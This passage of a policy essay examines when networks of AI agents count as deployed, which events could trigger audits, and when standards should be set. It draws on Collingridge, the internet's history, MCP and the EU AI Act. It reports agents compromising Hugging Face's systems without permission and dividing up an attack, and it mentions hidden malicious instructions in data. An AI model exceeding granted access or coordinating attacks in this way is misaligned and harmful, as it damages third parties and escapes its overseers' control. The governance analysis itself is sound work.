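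The forum also changed without anyone releasing a new agent. Each agent's software regularly downloaded a checklist from Moltbook's server and carried it out. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes to the platform's instructions during the 40 days. After a redesign of the checklist in March, daily posts fell by half. Firm limits, such as a cap on how often an agent could post, changed behaviour at once, while general advice to vote for good posts had no effect until the operator made it a step in the checklist. The study compared behaviour before and after each change, with no group of agents left on the old instructions, so other events may explain part of the difference.

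A security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, and every agent had to log in again after the restart on 3 February. An operator with a standard to apply could have checked all the agents then. When agents meet on the open web, there is no shared login at which an operator could check them all.

The network was large, but its agents rarely had back-and-forth exchanges. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 85.6% of threads with comments, no comment received a reply. Only 3.3% of interactions between pairs of agents went both ways, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms.

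It is also unclear how much of the activity came from agents acting on their own. Li reasoned that an agent on a fixed schedule should post at regular intervals, while an owner who prompts it by hand makes the timing irregular. On this basis, 15.3% of the 9,838 authors with enough posts to assess looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents but attributed it to automation, because the agents acted in bursts too fast for a person. Both readings could be right, since Li counted only posts and covered far more authors, but if so, irregular timing alone can't distinguish a person from a program. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), another study of the forum, did not independently check that its accounts were non-human.

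### Two questions in place of a launch date

These cases suggest defining deployment by what the agents can do, regardless of whether there was a launch or what their owner intended. Under this definition, a network counts as deployed once its agents can affect one another and their actions can reach people or systems outside a closed test.

By this definition, OpenAI had a deployed network by 26 May, 46 days before agents began to compromise Hugging Face. Moltbook was deployed from its first day. The repair marketplace would be deployed once the first shop's agent dealt with the insurer's agent over a real claim. A simulated market inside a sealed computer is not a deployed network because it meets only the first condition. Anthropic's runs met only the second, so they were deployments of single agents.

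But an owner may not know the answer to either question, as Anthropic and OpenAI didn't. A workable rule should therefore be based on events that somebody can observe and date. Existing laws have their own triggers, but the six events below are options for triggering a duty to audit a network.

| Possible trigger | Who could measure it | How to avoid it | How it could misfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| First internal use with network access | The developer, or the firm that hosts its tests | Call the use "training" or "research" | The developer may be wrong about what its agents can reach |
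| Public release | Anyone | Keep the system internal or share it only with partners | Each agent has a release date but the network has none |
| Crossing an organisational boundary | Either organisation, or a marketplace operator | Have a person copy messages between agents | A routine web search counts, while an unnoticed visiting agent doesn't |
| Number of connected agents | Whoever runs the shared platform | Split the network into groups below the limit | Idle registrations count as much as busy agents |
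| Authority to spend or change systems | The bank or system owner that grants it | Divide a large permission among many agents | Agents may use access that nobody granted |
| Share of agents on one model | Model suppliers in part; a platform operator if members must declare their models | Give versions of one model different names | Three agents in one office can reach 100% |

### How the triggers compare

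A duty that begins at first internal use with network access can apply early enough to prevent an incident like OpenAI's, depending on its wording. If "access" meant only intended access, the duty would have covered AISI's tests but not OpenAI's or Anthropic's. A safer wording would presume that agents can reach the internet and each other until the developer shows by testing that they can't. It would also name training and evaluation, since OpenAI's agents left their first notes during training.

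Auditing every run could become expensive. Anthropic would have had to audit more than 141,000 runs to cover the six that went wrong. It would be cheaper to audit each test environment, including the services its agents share, and to repeat the audit when the environment changes. This would also address the cause more directly, because one faulty environment can affect thousands of runs.

Public release is the deployment threshold with the clearest date, but it leaves the largest gap in coverage. AISI distinguishes deployment inside AI laboratories, to trusted partners and to the public, and a developer could run a large network in the first two stages without ever reaching the third. Public release is still a sensible time to check an individual agent, because many strangers will start using it and the supplier can still change it.

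Crossing an organisational boundary is a suitable trigger in the federated setting. The marketplace operator can see when a new shop connects, and the shop has a reason to cooperate because it wants the work. The trigger suits a laboratory less well. OpenAI's agents crossed into Hugging Face's systems without permission, so the harm had already begun when they crossed. The trigger also wouldn't cover a company that runs hundreds of agents entirely internally.

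The number of connected agents depends heavily on what an auditor counts. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registrations on the forum Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 120,811 agents that had written a post, and a count of the human owners would be lower still. Moltbook would therefore meet a threshold of one million if the auditor counted registrations, but not if they counted agents that had posted or human owners. The count can also change within hours, as it does when the insurer copies its assessment agent after a storm.

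A network's size is a poor guide to its danger. Moltbook had about 100 times as many posting agents as OpenAI's message board had participants. Volume per agent was similar, averaging about 66 posts and comments over 40 days on Moltbook and about 58 messages and files over five days on OpenAI's board. The two differed more in whether agents acted on what others wrote. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Counting delegated tasks would be more informative than counting accounts, though only someone with the logs could do it.

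Authority to spend money or change systems is closer to the harm. The bank or system owner that grants the authority has a record of it and can withhold it until an audit is complete. The limit would have to apply to all copies together. If each of the insurer's forty assessment agents could approve $500, none would look important alone, but together they could approve $20,000 in a minute. But permission lists show only the authority that someone granted, and OpenAI's agents had no permission to change anything at Hugging Face.

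A threshold based on the share of agents using one model addresses a different danger, a correlated failure that can disable a whole fleet in one day. It needs a minimum network size, or it would apply to every small office that buys from one supplier. The share must also be measured by someone who can see the whole network, because a supplier knows its own customers but not how many agents run on its rivals' models. The share can even change through no action of the companies it affects. If 400 of 1,000 agents in a marketplace use one model and 300 use another, and the second supplier closes, the first model's share could rise from 40% to 70% in a week as those 300 agents switch to it. It would be odd to charge the repair shops for an audit that their own choices did not cause, so this duty fits the marketplace operator better.

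An audit required whenever any one of the six applies would be hard to avoid, but it would also catch much harmless activity. Requiring several at once would spare small users, but a company could avoid the audit by staying below just one limit. A lighter first step can soften this trade-off. Biometric Update describes a proposal by Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University under which developers would confidentially notify a regulator when a model combines serious cyberattack ability with foreseeable exposure. Companies could give a similar notice for networks after first connecting agents internally, and face a full audit only when the agents gain outside authority or start dealing with other organisations' agents.

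One audit can't cover a network that keeps changing, whatever triggers the audit. Fusco proposes reassessment after updates and after safeguards fail. On Moltbook, an audit after every change of instructions would have meant about one a week. Findings by Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest a narrower rule that would require a new check after changes to firm limits or to the steps agents carry out, but not after changes to general advice. The same rule could cover a change of model, since a supplier can alter every agent built on a model overnight while the agents' owners still see the same product name.

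## Should standards come before wide use, or after experience?

If audits are to begin when two companies first connect their agents, someone must write the criteria beforehand. But people who have never seen such a network operate may write the wrong criteria. Governments and engineers also had to choose when to set standards for cars, nuclear power and the internet.

### Collingridge's dilemma

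The best-known account of this problem is in David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow."

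The repair marketplace could face this problem with its logs. In the first month it has three member shops, and the operator can change the log format by calling each of them, but doesn't yet know which details an investigator will need. Two years later, a dispute over rising prices might show that the logs should have recorded which model each agent ran on. By then, hundreds of shops have built their invoicing and tax software around the old format. Collingridge called this build-up of dependence "entrenchment".

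*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) points out that Collingridge was vague about what "early" and "late" mean. This matters for AI agents because a network can be early by one measure and late by another. In mid-2026, MCP was in wide use, so it was already late to change the message format. But companies still rarely connected their agents to other companies' agents, so it was early to write rules for dealings between companies.

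Collingridge advised decision-makers to keep some control by preferring choices they could correct cheaply. Genus and Stirling explain two of his tests for such choices. The first is a low "control cost", which means that a remedy costs little to apply after a mistake. The second is insensitivity to error, which means that people can find and fix a mistake quickly, and that having made it costs little more than having chosen correctly from the start. These tests apply to standards as well as to technologies, since a standard can also turn out to be a mistake.

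*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article on forty years of environmental and safety regulation, argues that the dilemma is real but less disabling than it sounds. Governments often controlled a new technology well when it caused harm in a familiar way, as when a new industrial process emitted a known pollutant. Aviation and nuclear power were harder to analyse, but a fairly small number of competent organisations ran them and built in several layers of protection. Control was more difficult when the harm had a new cause or depended on how people responded, or when the technology was diffuse and loosely defined.

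Networks of agents have both old and new problems. Forged identities, missing records and price-fixing are old problems with known remedies. Hundreds of agents dividing up an attack, as OpenAI's did in July, is a newer one. Like an airline, an insurer that runs all its own agents can train, monitor and stop the whole system, but no organisation can do that on the open web.

### The case for acting early

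A protocol becomes more useful as more people adopt it, because each user can reach more others. This network effect also makes the protocol harder to change, since a user who switches to a safer version may gain nothing until the others switch too. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) argue on this basis in *From TCP/IP to MCP* that agent protocols could build up a security deficit that becomes harder to repair with every new user.

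Adding security after a system is in wide use faces both practical and economic obstacles. The practical ones include replacing software without interrupting service and keeping new versions compatible with old ones. Attackers can exploit that compatibility by steering a connection back to the old, weaker version. The economic obstacles remain even when the work is easy. If a repair shop adds cryptographic signatures to the bids it sends an insurer, it pays the whole cost, but the signatures protect nobody until the insurer's agent checks them. The insurer has little reason to check while few shops sign. People who are used to a free, insecure version may also refuse to pay for a secure one that they would have bought if it had been the only choice.

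The main weakness of this argument is that network effects entrench mistakes too. If the operator sets a poor log format early, each new shop that joins makes it harder to replace. Network effects make an early decision matter more, but they are a reason to set a standard early only if it is likely to be roughly right or easy to fix later.

A separate argument for setting standards early is that harm can spread quickly. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, base it on the study of systems with many interacting parts, such as power grids, financial markets and epidemics. In these systems a small failure can cascade, multiplying the damage. Good evidence about the size of the danger tends to arrive after the damage has spread, when the same intervention may no longer work. For example, closing borders can contain a disease before it has crossed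 them but does much less afterwards. Kolt and colleagues conclude that the case for a strong measure can weaken over time, even as the evidence improves.

The value of a precaution depends heavily on whether the damage it prevents would grow, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a fault in a network of agents causes $10,000 of damage in its first month, and a precaution that would prevent it also costs $10,000 a month. If the monthly damage stays constant, the precaution costs as much as it saves. If the monthly damage doubles each month, the total reaches $630,000 after six months and about $41 million after a year, while a year of the precaution costs $120,000.

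Kolt and colleagues therefore want regulators to act on interim evidence when a risk can spread like this. If testers who attack a system find a dangerous ability midway through testing, a regulator might tighten a safety standard without waiting for the final results or for a study that gives precise probabilities. Critics of precaution say it fails a cost-benefit test because society loses the gains from new technology. Kolt and colleagues reply that the test itself can favour precaution, because the harms from delay often multiply while the losses from acting early often only add up.

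That reply depends on both uses of "often". Waiting does little harm if errors die out after a few agents but a lot if they keep spreading, and the agents' individual test scores may not show which will happen. The harm from acting early can also multiply if a badly designed requirement spreads with every new member. Kolt and colleagues partly allow for this by making the decision depend on how closely the AI is connected to other systems, and they expect less severe risks in closed environments. They leave setting actual thresholds to later research.

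### The case for waiting

The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan makes a prominent case for waiting. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, quote its warning against "smothering" AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage". The plan's premise is that companies innovate faster with fewer rules.

Eguiluz and colleagues use the history of medicines and aviation to address this question. After the drug thalidomide caused severe abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies, the United States required rigorous trials of new drugs. In 1959, the chance of a fatal crash for an air passenger in the United States or Canada was 1 in 25,000 per departure. In recent years, the odds of a fatal accident in the United States or the EU have been about 1 in 29 million, and air travel has grown into a mass industry under strict rules.

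These cases are good evidence that an industry can thrive under regulation, but they aren't evidence for regulating it early. Drug companies had sold medicines for generations before thalidomide, and airlines had carried passengers for decades before Congress created the Federal Aviation Administration in 1958. Better engines and navigation also account for some of the gain in safety. A supporter of the Action Plan could accept this history and still think the rules should be written only after some accidents have happened.

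The clearest reason to wait is that the evidence is limited. The experiments on collusion and cascades used few runs or simplified markets, and there are few field reports of agents from different companies working together. Bucknall and colleagues, who favour early security, say they have not measured a security deficit in MCP and argue only that the conditions for one are present.

But absence of evidence has misled regulators before. The European Environment Agency's 2001 report *Late lessons* reviewed hazards that governments had been slow to control. In most of its case studies, misplaced certainty that there was no harm helped to delay action. One of its twelve lessons is to avoid "paralysis by analysis" where there are reasonable grounds for concern. Because the report collects late responses to real hazards, it can't establish how often early warnings are false alarms. It is therefore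 better evidence that waiting can go wrong than that acting early is usually worthwhile.

A standard can also lock in a mistake. Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge called the Kehoe problem, after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s. His findings came to determine an official limit for safe lead exposure, and the limit was wrong. Few other experts worked on the subject, so few could correct him. The study of multi-agent systems is also young, and a limit on agents' behaviour written today might rest on the work of two or three research groups. Kolt and colleagues see a related danger in detailed rules that try to anticipate every case. They prefer open-ended standards that leave regulators some discretion, although companies may then find it harder to know whether they comply.

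Standards may burden small firms more than large ones. If meeting a standard costs $20,000 whatever a company's size, that is 5% of revenue for a repair shop with $400,000 in annual sales and 0.05% for a chain with $40 million. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*, warn that large firms can capture a standard, or tie it to their own products, so that it keeps competitors and exporters from poorer countries out of the market. They still want standards, because small firms also suffer when every country or platform makes different demands. A shop that bids on three marketplaces would rather produce one kind of log than three. Wasi and colleagues propose open standards, divided into modules with version numbers and supported by free reference software. This would reduce the cost per firm, though someone would have to pay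 for the software and maintain it.

Finally, a standard can create unwarranted confidence. Wasi and colleagues compare AI with information security, where the standard ISO 27001 covers how a company manages its security. Those procedures are fairly stable, but an AI model's behaviour is less so, and a certified model may respond differently to requests that the certifier never tried. In a network the other agents can change too, so a certificate issued in June might no longer describe the marketplace accurately in September. A buyer who relies on an outdated certificate could be worse off than one who knows that nobody has checked.

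Limiting a certificate to claims an auditor can support reduces this danger. A certificate for the marketplace could cover only the completeness of its logs in June and expire at the next major change, though it would offer less reassurance.

### What the internet's builders left out

The internet began as a small network of academics who mostly trusted one another. Its central protocols are IP, which addresses and routes packets of data, and TCP, which makes sure the packets arrive complete and in order. Bucknall and colleagues report that the early community considered strong security impractical and undesirable, since it would restrict the free flow of information between scholars.

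In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. It disabled more than 6,000 machines, about a tenth of those then on the internet. The network had relied on its users' good conduct, so a single user was able to disrupt it.

Around then Steve Bellovin described several flaws in the protocols themselves. The sending computer writes the sender's address on each packet, and the original protocols had no way to verify it. An attacker could therefore send packets with the address of a machine the target trusted. The target's replies went to the trusted machine, but they were predictable enough that the attacker could respond correctly without seeing them. The target would then run the attacker's commands without further checks. A payment agent that accepts any message labelled "from the assessment agent" has a similar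 weakness.

Engineers produced remedies, but users were slow to adopt them. Bucknall and colleagues give figures for four.

| Replacement | What it does | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| HTTPS, standardised in 2000 | Encrypts traffic between a browser and a website | In 2017 half of the most popular sites still used the unencrypted version by default |
| IPv6, standardised in 1998 | Replaces the older version of IP | About 50% of internet users in 2026 |
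| DNSSEC, introduced in 2005 | Authenticates the directory that turns website names into addresses | Still below 10% |
| RPKI | Helps to secure the routes that traffic takes between networks | Reached 50% only recently |

IPv6 is the weakest example of a security problem, because its main purpose was to provide more addresses. But it is still good evidence of how hard it is to switch to a new version that doesn't work with the old one.

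An early standard can leave most of a network unprotected for years if nobody has to use it. HTTPS had a standard only four years after the IETF, the body that maintains most internet protocols, published the first one for ordinary web traffic, but widespread adoption took much longer. Certificates cost money and were notoriously difficult to install, and a site worked well without one. Payment companies required encryption for card transactions, but most other sites had little reason to use it. That changed when Let's Encrypt made certificates cheap and easy to obtain, browsers began to warn visitors about insecure sites, and the US government ordered all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

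The internet also had one rapid and complete change of protocol. Its forerunner, ARPANET, ran on an older protocol called NCP, which could not connect networks of different kinds. The specifications for TCP and IP appeared in September 1981, and ARPANET switched NCP off permanently sixteen months later, on 1 January 1983. The network was small, and the US Department of Defense could order the change. After 28 years, IPv6 has reached only half of users, because nobody can order the whole internet to switch.

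Waiting to set a standard therefore causes much more difficulty in some settings than in others. The insurer can replace the log format of its three internal agents over a weekend. The marketplace operator can set a deadline for its members, though it may lose some of them. For agents that meet on the open web, a late change could take decades.

This history still doesn't prove that starting earlier would have been better overall. No internet with security built in from the 1970s exists for comparison. Compulsory encryption might have made the early network too slow or awkward to attract users, and a more convenient rival might have replaced it.

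MCP's maintainers have already retrofitted the protocol. In March 2025 they added an optional way for agents' software to log in to restricted servers. The method let a program register itself with a server on first contact, and many server developers lacked the expertise to set it up safely. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study that found a flaw in 96.6% of the servers it tested. In November 2025 the maintainers switched to a different method but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing software would still work.

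Both sides can cite this case. The maintainers wrote a rule early, found that it worked badly and replaced it within eight months, which suggests that early mistakes need not be permanent. But eight months of use was enough for the weaker method to remain in use after the rule was replaced.

A later dispute involved a more basic design choice. When MCP starts a tool on the user's own computer, its official software passes a command from a settings file to the operating system without checking it. In April 2026 the firm OX Security pointed out that anyone who could alter the file could run their own code. Anthropic replied that MCP relies on the settings being trustworthy, and that developers of the applications that use MCP must protect them. One proposed remedy, to launch only verified tools, would have stopped every existing tool of this type from starting until its author supplied new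 paperwork. This remedy would have been easier to adopt before thousands of authors had published their tools.

### The committee that wrote first

Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), the internet's main rival in the 1980s, took the opposite approach. It was a plan for a complete family of network protocols. ISO, the international standards organisation, developed it with the international body for telegraph and telephone standards. The European Community, the national telephone administrations and large manufacturers such as IBM supported it.

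National delegations negotiated OSI over many years and aimed to finish the specifications before anyone built the software. Reconciling their interests made the specifications so complex that different companies struggled to build systems that worked together. The IETF instead asked for working software alongside each proposal and revised its protocols after trying them out. David Clark, one of the internet's architects, summed up this approach in 1992 as "rough consensus and running code".

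By the early 1990s, many OSI standards committees were coordinating their work by email over TCP/IP. The rapid growth of the web after 1993 ended the contest between the two, and governments stopped trying to require OSI. Websites still use one part of OSI, the X.509 format for digital certificates, to prove their identity.

OSI's failure is weak evidence for waiting, because it had two problems, either of which could have caused it to fail. Its designers wrote the standards before they had experience, and the standards arrived after universities and researchers already depended on TCP/IP. TCP/IP succeeded with a specification that its designers published early and kept changing as they learned. The lesson for agent networks is more about how to set standards than when. Bucknall and colleagues advise governments to accept that working standards may come from outside the traditional bodies,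 whose slower procedures risk leaving them behind industry. That leaves open who should control such standards, which matters more once millions of agents depend on them.

Two other cases separate the question of how to set standards from the question of when to set them. Both cases appear in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), which studies how other industries made their rules and systems work together.

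Telegraph operators had about two decades of experience before twenty states signed the International Telegraph Convention in Paris in 1865. Each country had built its own network, so messages stopped at the border until governments agreed on common rules. The late start was manageable because a government department ran the telegraph in many countries, so the twenty signatories could bind most of the networks involved. No comparable group could sign on behalf of the owners of millions of private AI agents.

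The European Commission defined nanomaterials before reliable methods existed to apply the definition to many products. In 2011 it recommended counting a material as a nanomaterial if at least half of its particles measured between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. Laboratories could not reliably count such small particles in many products, so a company could be unable to tell whether its product met the 50% threshold. The EU had to fund a research project, NanoDefine, to develop better methods. The Commission revised its definition in 2022.

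One of the four lessons Faveri and colleagues draw from their cases is to set standards for definitions and measurement early. The nanomaterial case suggests that measurement should come first. A regulator who capped "coordinated behaviour" among agents at 10% could not tell whether a network met the cap without an agreed way to measure coordination.

### Where the internet comparison breaks down

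Agent protocols are spreading much faster than the internet did. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 possible MCP servers by February 2026, about 15 months after the protocol's launch. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers. The internet's protocols grew out of publicly funded research, while private companies developed MCP and its rivals commercially. There may be less time to notice a mistake, and a company may hesitate to fix one if doing so harms its products.

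Some of the weaknesses are also in the agents themselves, and a better protocol can't fix those. An encrypted connection delivers malicious instructions as reliably as honest ones. Bucknall and colleagues compare these attacks to online scams. Human gullibility changes little from year to year, but developers update models every few months, and a new model may resist an old trick or be vulnerable to a new one. Problems of this kind may not yet have an adequate remedy to standardise.

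Bucknall and colleagues think agent protocols could face difficulties at least as great as the internet's. Fast growth supports their view, but they don't establish it. Many developers build on the same official MCP software kits, so a fix to those kits could reach much of the network in one update. Browser makers had similar influence when they began to warn users about insecure websites. Coding agents might also do some of the tedious work of converting old software. Retrofitting agent protocols could therefore be easier than retrofitting the internet was, especially if the new version works alongside the old.

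The comparison also doesn't cover numerical limits, which are an important class of rules. Internet protocols specify how computers format and deliver messages. They don't limit how often a trader may change a price or how many agents may run on one model. The history of HTTPS can inform decisions about identity checks or logs, but it has little bearing on whether a price limit should be 5% or 50%.

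### A simple rule for timing

The arguments on both sides come down to four quantities, which a regulator or marketplace operator can put into one comparison. It is an illustration, not an established formula:

*Set the standard now if H + R > p × C.*

- H is the expected harm during the wait that the standard would have prevented.
- R is the added retrofit cost, meaning the extra cost of introducing the standard later.
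- p is the chance that the early standard is wrong.
- C is the cost of correcting it, including any damage it does before somebody corrects it.

Suppose the repair marketplace has 50 member shops and its operator expects 1,000 in two years. The operator is considering a common log format and a rule that no agent may raise its prices by more than 5% in a day. It can introduce each one now or in two years. The figures are invented.

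| | Log format | 5% price limit |
|---|---|---|
| Harm while waiting (H) | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| Added retrofit cost (R) | $760,000 | $10,000 |
| H + R | $860,000 | $310,000 |
| Chance of being wrong (p) | 40% | 80% |
| Cost of correcting it (C) | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| p × C | $120,000 | $480,000 |
| Decision | Set it now | Wait |

Most of the case for the log format comes from the cost of retrofitting. A shop pays $200 to include the format when it first builds its software, but $1,000 to add it afterwards. If the operator waits, the 950 shops that join in the meantime each pay an extra $800, or $760,000 in total. A mistake in the format would be fairly cheap to fix. If the operator forgot to include the agent's model, each of the 1,000 shops could add that field for $300. Even if a mistake were certain, the operator should still go ahead, because the fix would cost $300,000 in total,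 well below $860,000.

The price limit is different because the operator enforces it on its own server. Introducing it in two years would cost only $10,000 more than introducing it now, so starting now gains the operator little beyond two years of protection. The operator also has little idea what the right limit is. After a hailstorm, the price of headlamps might rise by 20% in a day for good reasons, and a 5% limit would force honest shops to sell at a loss or leave. The operator could change the limit in a minute, but that wouldn't bring those shops back, and their losses make up most of the $600,000. Waiting is the better choice here, even though the expected harm is three times as high as for the log format.

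Different estimates could easily change the conclusion about the limit. If the operator put the chance of error at 50%, p × C would fall to $300,000, and it should introduce the limit now. It should also do so if the harm grew as Kolt and colleagues fear, since damage that started at $10,000 a month and doubled every month would total more than $480,000 within six months. Nobody can estimate these quantities with much confidence for a real network, so the rule is more useful for identifying which guess a disagreement depends on than for settling it.

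The formula also adds up costs that fall on different people. The operator and the shops pay for a new log format, while customers pay for an undetected price rise. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a typical pattern in which the benefits of a new technology are immediate and go to identifiable people, while the harms are delayed and spread across many. An operator that counted only its own costs would therefore tend to wait too long. Genus and Stirling criticise Collingridge for not explaining how to decide who counts as affected or how to give those people real influence, and the formula doesn't cover either question.

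Instead of imposing the 5% limit or doing nothing, the operator could send any daily rise above 5% to a person for approval. Suppose this prevented only $200,000 of the harm, but a badly chosen threshold caused delays costing $100,000 instead of driving shops away. H + R would be $210,000 and p × C would be $80,000, so the operator should start now. This follows Collingridge's advice to favor decisions that are cheap to correct when they are likely to be wrong.

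Waiting for a better number helps only if the operator keeps usable logs in the meantime. The operator might learn from two years of logs how prices move after storms, and so reduce the chance of error from 80% to 20%. With the other figures unchanged, p × C would then be $120,000, and the limit would be worth introducing. Without usable logs, the chance of error could still be 80% after two years.

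## How quickly are standards made, and how quickly do agents spread?

The operator of one marketplace can choose a log format and announce it the same day. A standard that insurers and repair shops in many countries will accept takes much longer, because formal standards bodies work by consensus. If agents spread faster than those bodies can agree, supporters of early standards have to start before the need is obvious or find a quicker procedure.

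### From proposal to publication

ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, write international AI standards in a joint committee. The committee's members are national standards bodies, which send experts and vote on behalf of their countries. A project normally goes through six stages.

| Stage | What happens | Length of the ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members vote on whether to start the project and offer experts | 12 weeks |
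| Working drafts | A small group of experts writes the text | None |
| Committee draft | The committee's members comment on the text | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Enquiry | All national bodies consult at home, vote and comment | 12 weeks |
| Final draft | National bodies vote yes or no | 8 weeks |
| Publication | ISO and the IEC issue the standard | None |

ISO allows 18, 24 or 36 months between approval of the proposal and publication, and puts the usual total at about three years. After approval, the shortest set of ballots takes 28 weeks, or about six months of a 36-month project. Experts spend most of the remaining time writing drafts and answering comments. A committee can skip the final vote if the enquiry stage led to no technical changes, but this saves little time when the experts disagree about the content.

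CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC, follow a similar path, with a 12-week enquiry and an 8-week formal vote. A standard that supports an EU law has an extra step at each end. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission starts by requesting the standard and listing the legal requirements it should cover. After publication, the Commission checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard gains a "presumption of conformity", so the authorities have to prove that it broke the law. Standards with this status are called harmonised standards.

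### Why the European AI standards came late

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In May 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards to support those duties. The deadline was April 2025, according to *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a Council of the EU presentation on the drafting committee's work, though Euronews (2025) gave it as August 2025. In April 2025 the two bodies told Euronews that the work would run into 2026. The Commission then set a new deadline of August 2026, the month the high-risk duties were due to begin. Even if every standard had met that deadline, companies would have had almost no time to apply them.

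CEN and CENELEC adopted the first one, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026. The Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It took 38 months from the original request to adoption, and 41 to legal effect. EN 18286 covers how a provider governs, documents and controls its AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (late July 2026) describes it as one of the first parts of a larger set that will include risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

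The Commission requested standards in ten areas, none of which is specifically about how AI systems affect one another. Logging matters most to anyone who has to audit a network, but a logging standard for individual systems won't necessarily make two companies' records match.

The committee's presentation attributes the delay to technical complexity, the time it takes to build consensus and the many experts who were new to drafting standards. The work also involved many people. CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* reports that over 300 people from 24 countries attended a meeting in May 2025, and that more than 1,000 other specialists took part through national committees.

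ISO/IEC 42001 already covered the management of AI, but the Commission judged that its goals and definitions did not match the Act and asked for a new standard. The Commission had also made its request 14 months before the final Act appeared, so the committee's experts began work on requirements that lawmakers could still change.

Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, adds in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* that the experts argued heatedly over working methods, governance and who could take part. Smith sees these arguments as a real conflict between speed and technical quality. None of these accounts establishes how much each cause contributed. But a standard for networks of agents would probably face most of the same difficulties, since the subject is new, with few experts and little earlier work to copy.

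In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took exceptional steps to speed up the development of standards. According to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the enquiry on a draft was positive, the two bodies would skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. The vote takes only eight weeks, so postponing the comments probably saves more time, but it also allows the first version to contain faults that reviewers have already reported.

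The law firm CMS reported that several committee members had warned that these measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Concerns about openness continued after the first standard appeared. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a request in November for more transparency in how the standards bodies work.

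On 30 September 2025, the technical board also postponed new AI projects that were not directly linked to the Commission's request. According to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation, work on a new proposal could begin only after the public enquiry on the requested standards and the handling of its comments. A proposal for a standard on networks of agents would therefore have had to wait, even if everyone had agreed that it was useful, while the experts who could have started it worked on the late standards.

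The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* lists the delayed standards among the official reasons, along with the late creation of national authorities.

### What 70,000 servers show

Anthropic released MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools, in November 2024. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 possible servers by February 2026, an average of more than 4,600 new ones a month. In those 15 months, CEN and CENELEC published none of the standards that the Commission had requested for the AI Act.

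The comparison is uneven because it sets how quickly one product spread against how quickly another was written. MCP also started with a specification that one company could publish without a ballot. Still, developers can build a great deal on an informal standard while a formal one is in draft. By the time a committee agrees on how agents should log in to tools, tens of thousands of servers may already do it differently.

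The count of MCP servers is much less informative about agents that interact. An MCP server gives agents access to a tool, such as a calendar or a claims database, and is not itself an agent. "Possible" servers may include abandoned experiments and duplicates, while a public count can miss servers inside companies. A server also counts once whether it handles one request a year or a million a day. Agents may also message each other directly over A2A or another channel, without using an MCP server.

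Even a perfect count of servers would not measure how many agents can affect one another. If ten agents each use a separate server and share nothing, there are no links between them. If all ten instead read and write a shared claims database on one server, 45 pairs of agents can influence each other through it.

A better measure would be how many agents with different owners exchange work each month, and what share of that work leads to a payment or a change in someone's system. Marketplace operators could count this for their own members, but nobody has the records for the open web.

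The server count is therefore good evidence that standards for message formats and logins are already late. It is weak evidence about whether standards for the behaviour of whole networks are late too, because agents from different companies still seemed to interact rarely in mid-2026.

### What NIST is working on

NIST, the US standards institute, launched a programme for AI agents on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* says the programme will support industry-led standards and open protocols, and carry out research on agent security and identity. NIST intends to produce voluntary guidelines that contribute to other organisations' standards, so the launch did not begin the process of making a formal standard.

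The initiative began mainly with questions. In January, NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* asked how to measure an agent's security and how to limit and monitor its access. The threats it describes mostly involve an agent and its tools, such as malicious instructions hidden in data. A separate paper asked how existing methods for identifying users and granting permissions could apply to agents. NIST also planned meetings in April with people from finance, health care and education.

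NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) covers interaction between agents. It says that its identity research should enable secure "multi-agent interactions", and the law firm Pillsbury expected work on reliable interaction among agents from different vendors. Both concern whether agents can connect safely and recognise each other, but the published plans do not include a test for collusion or for errors that spread through a network.

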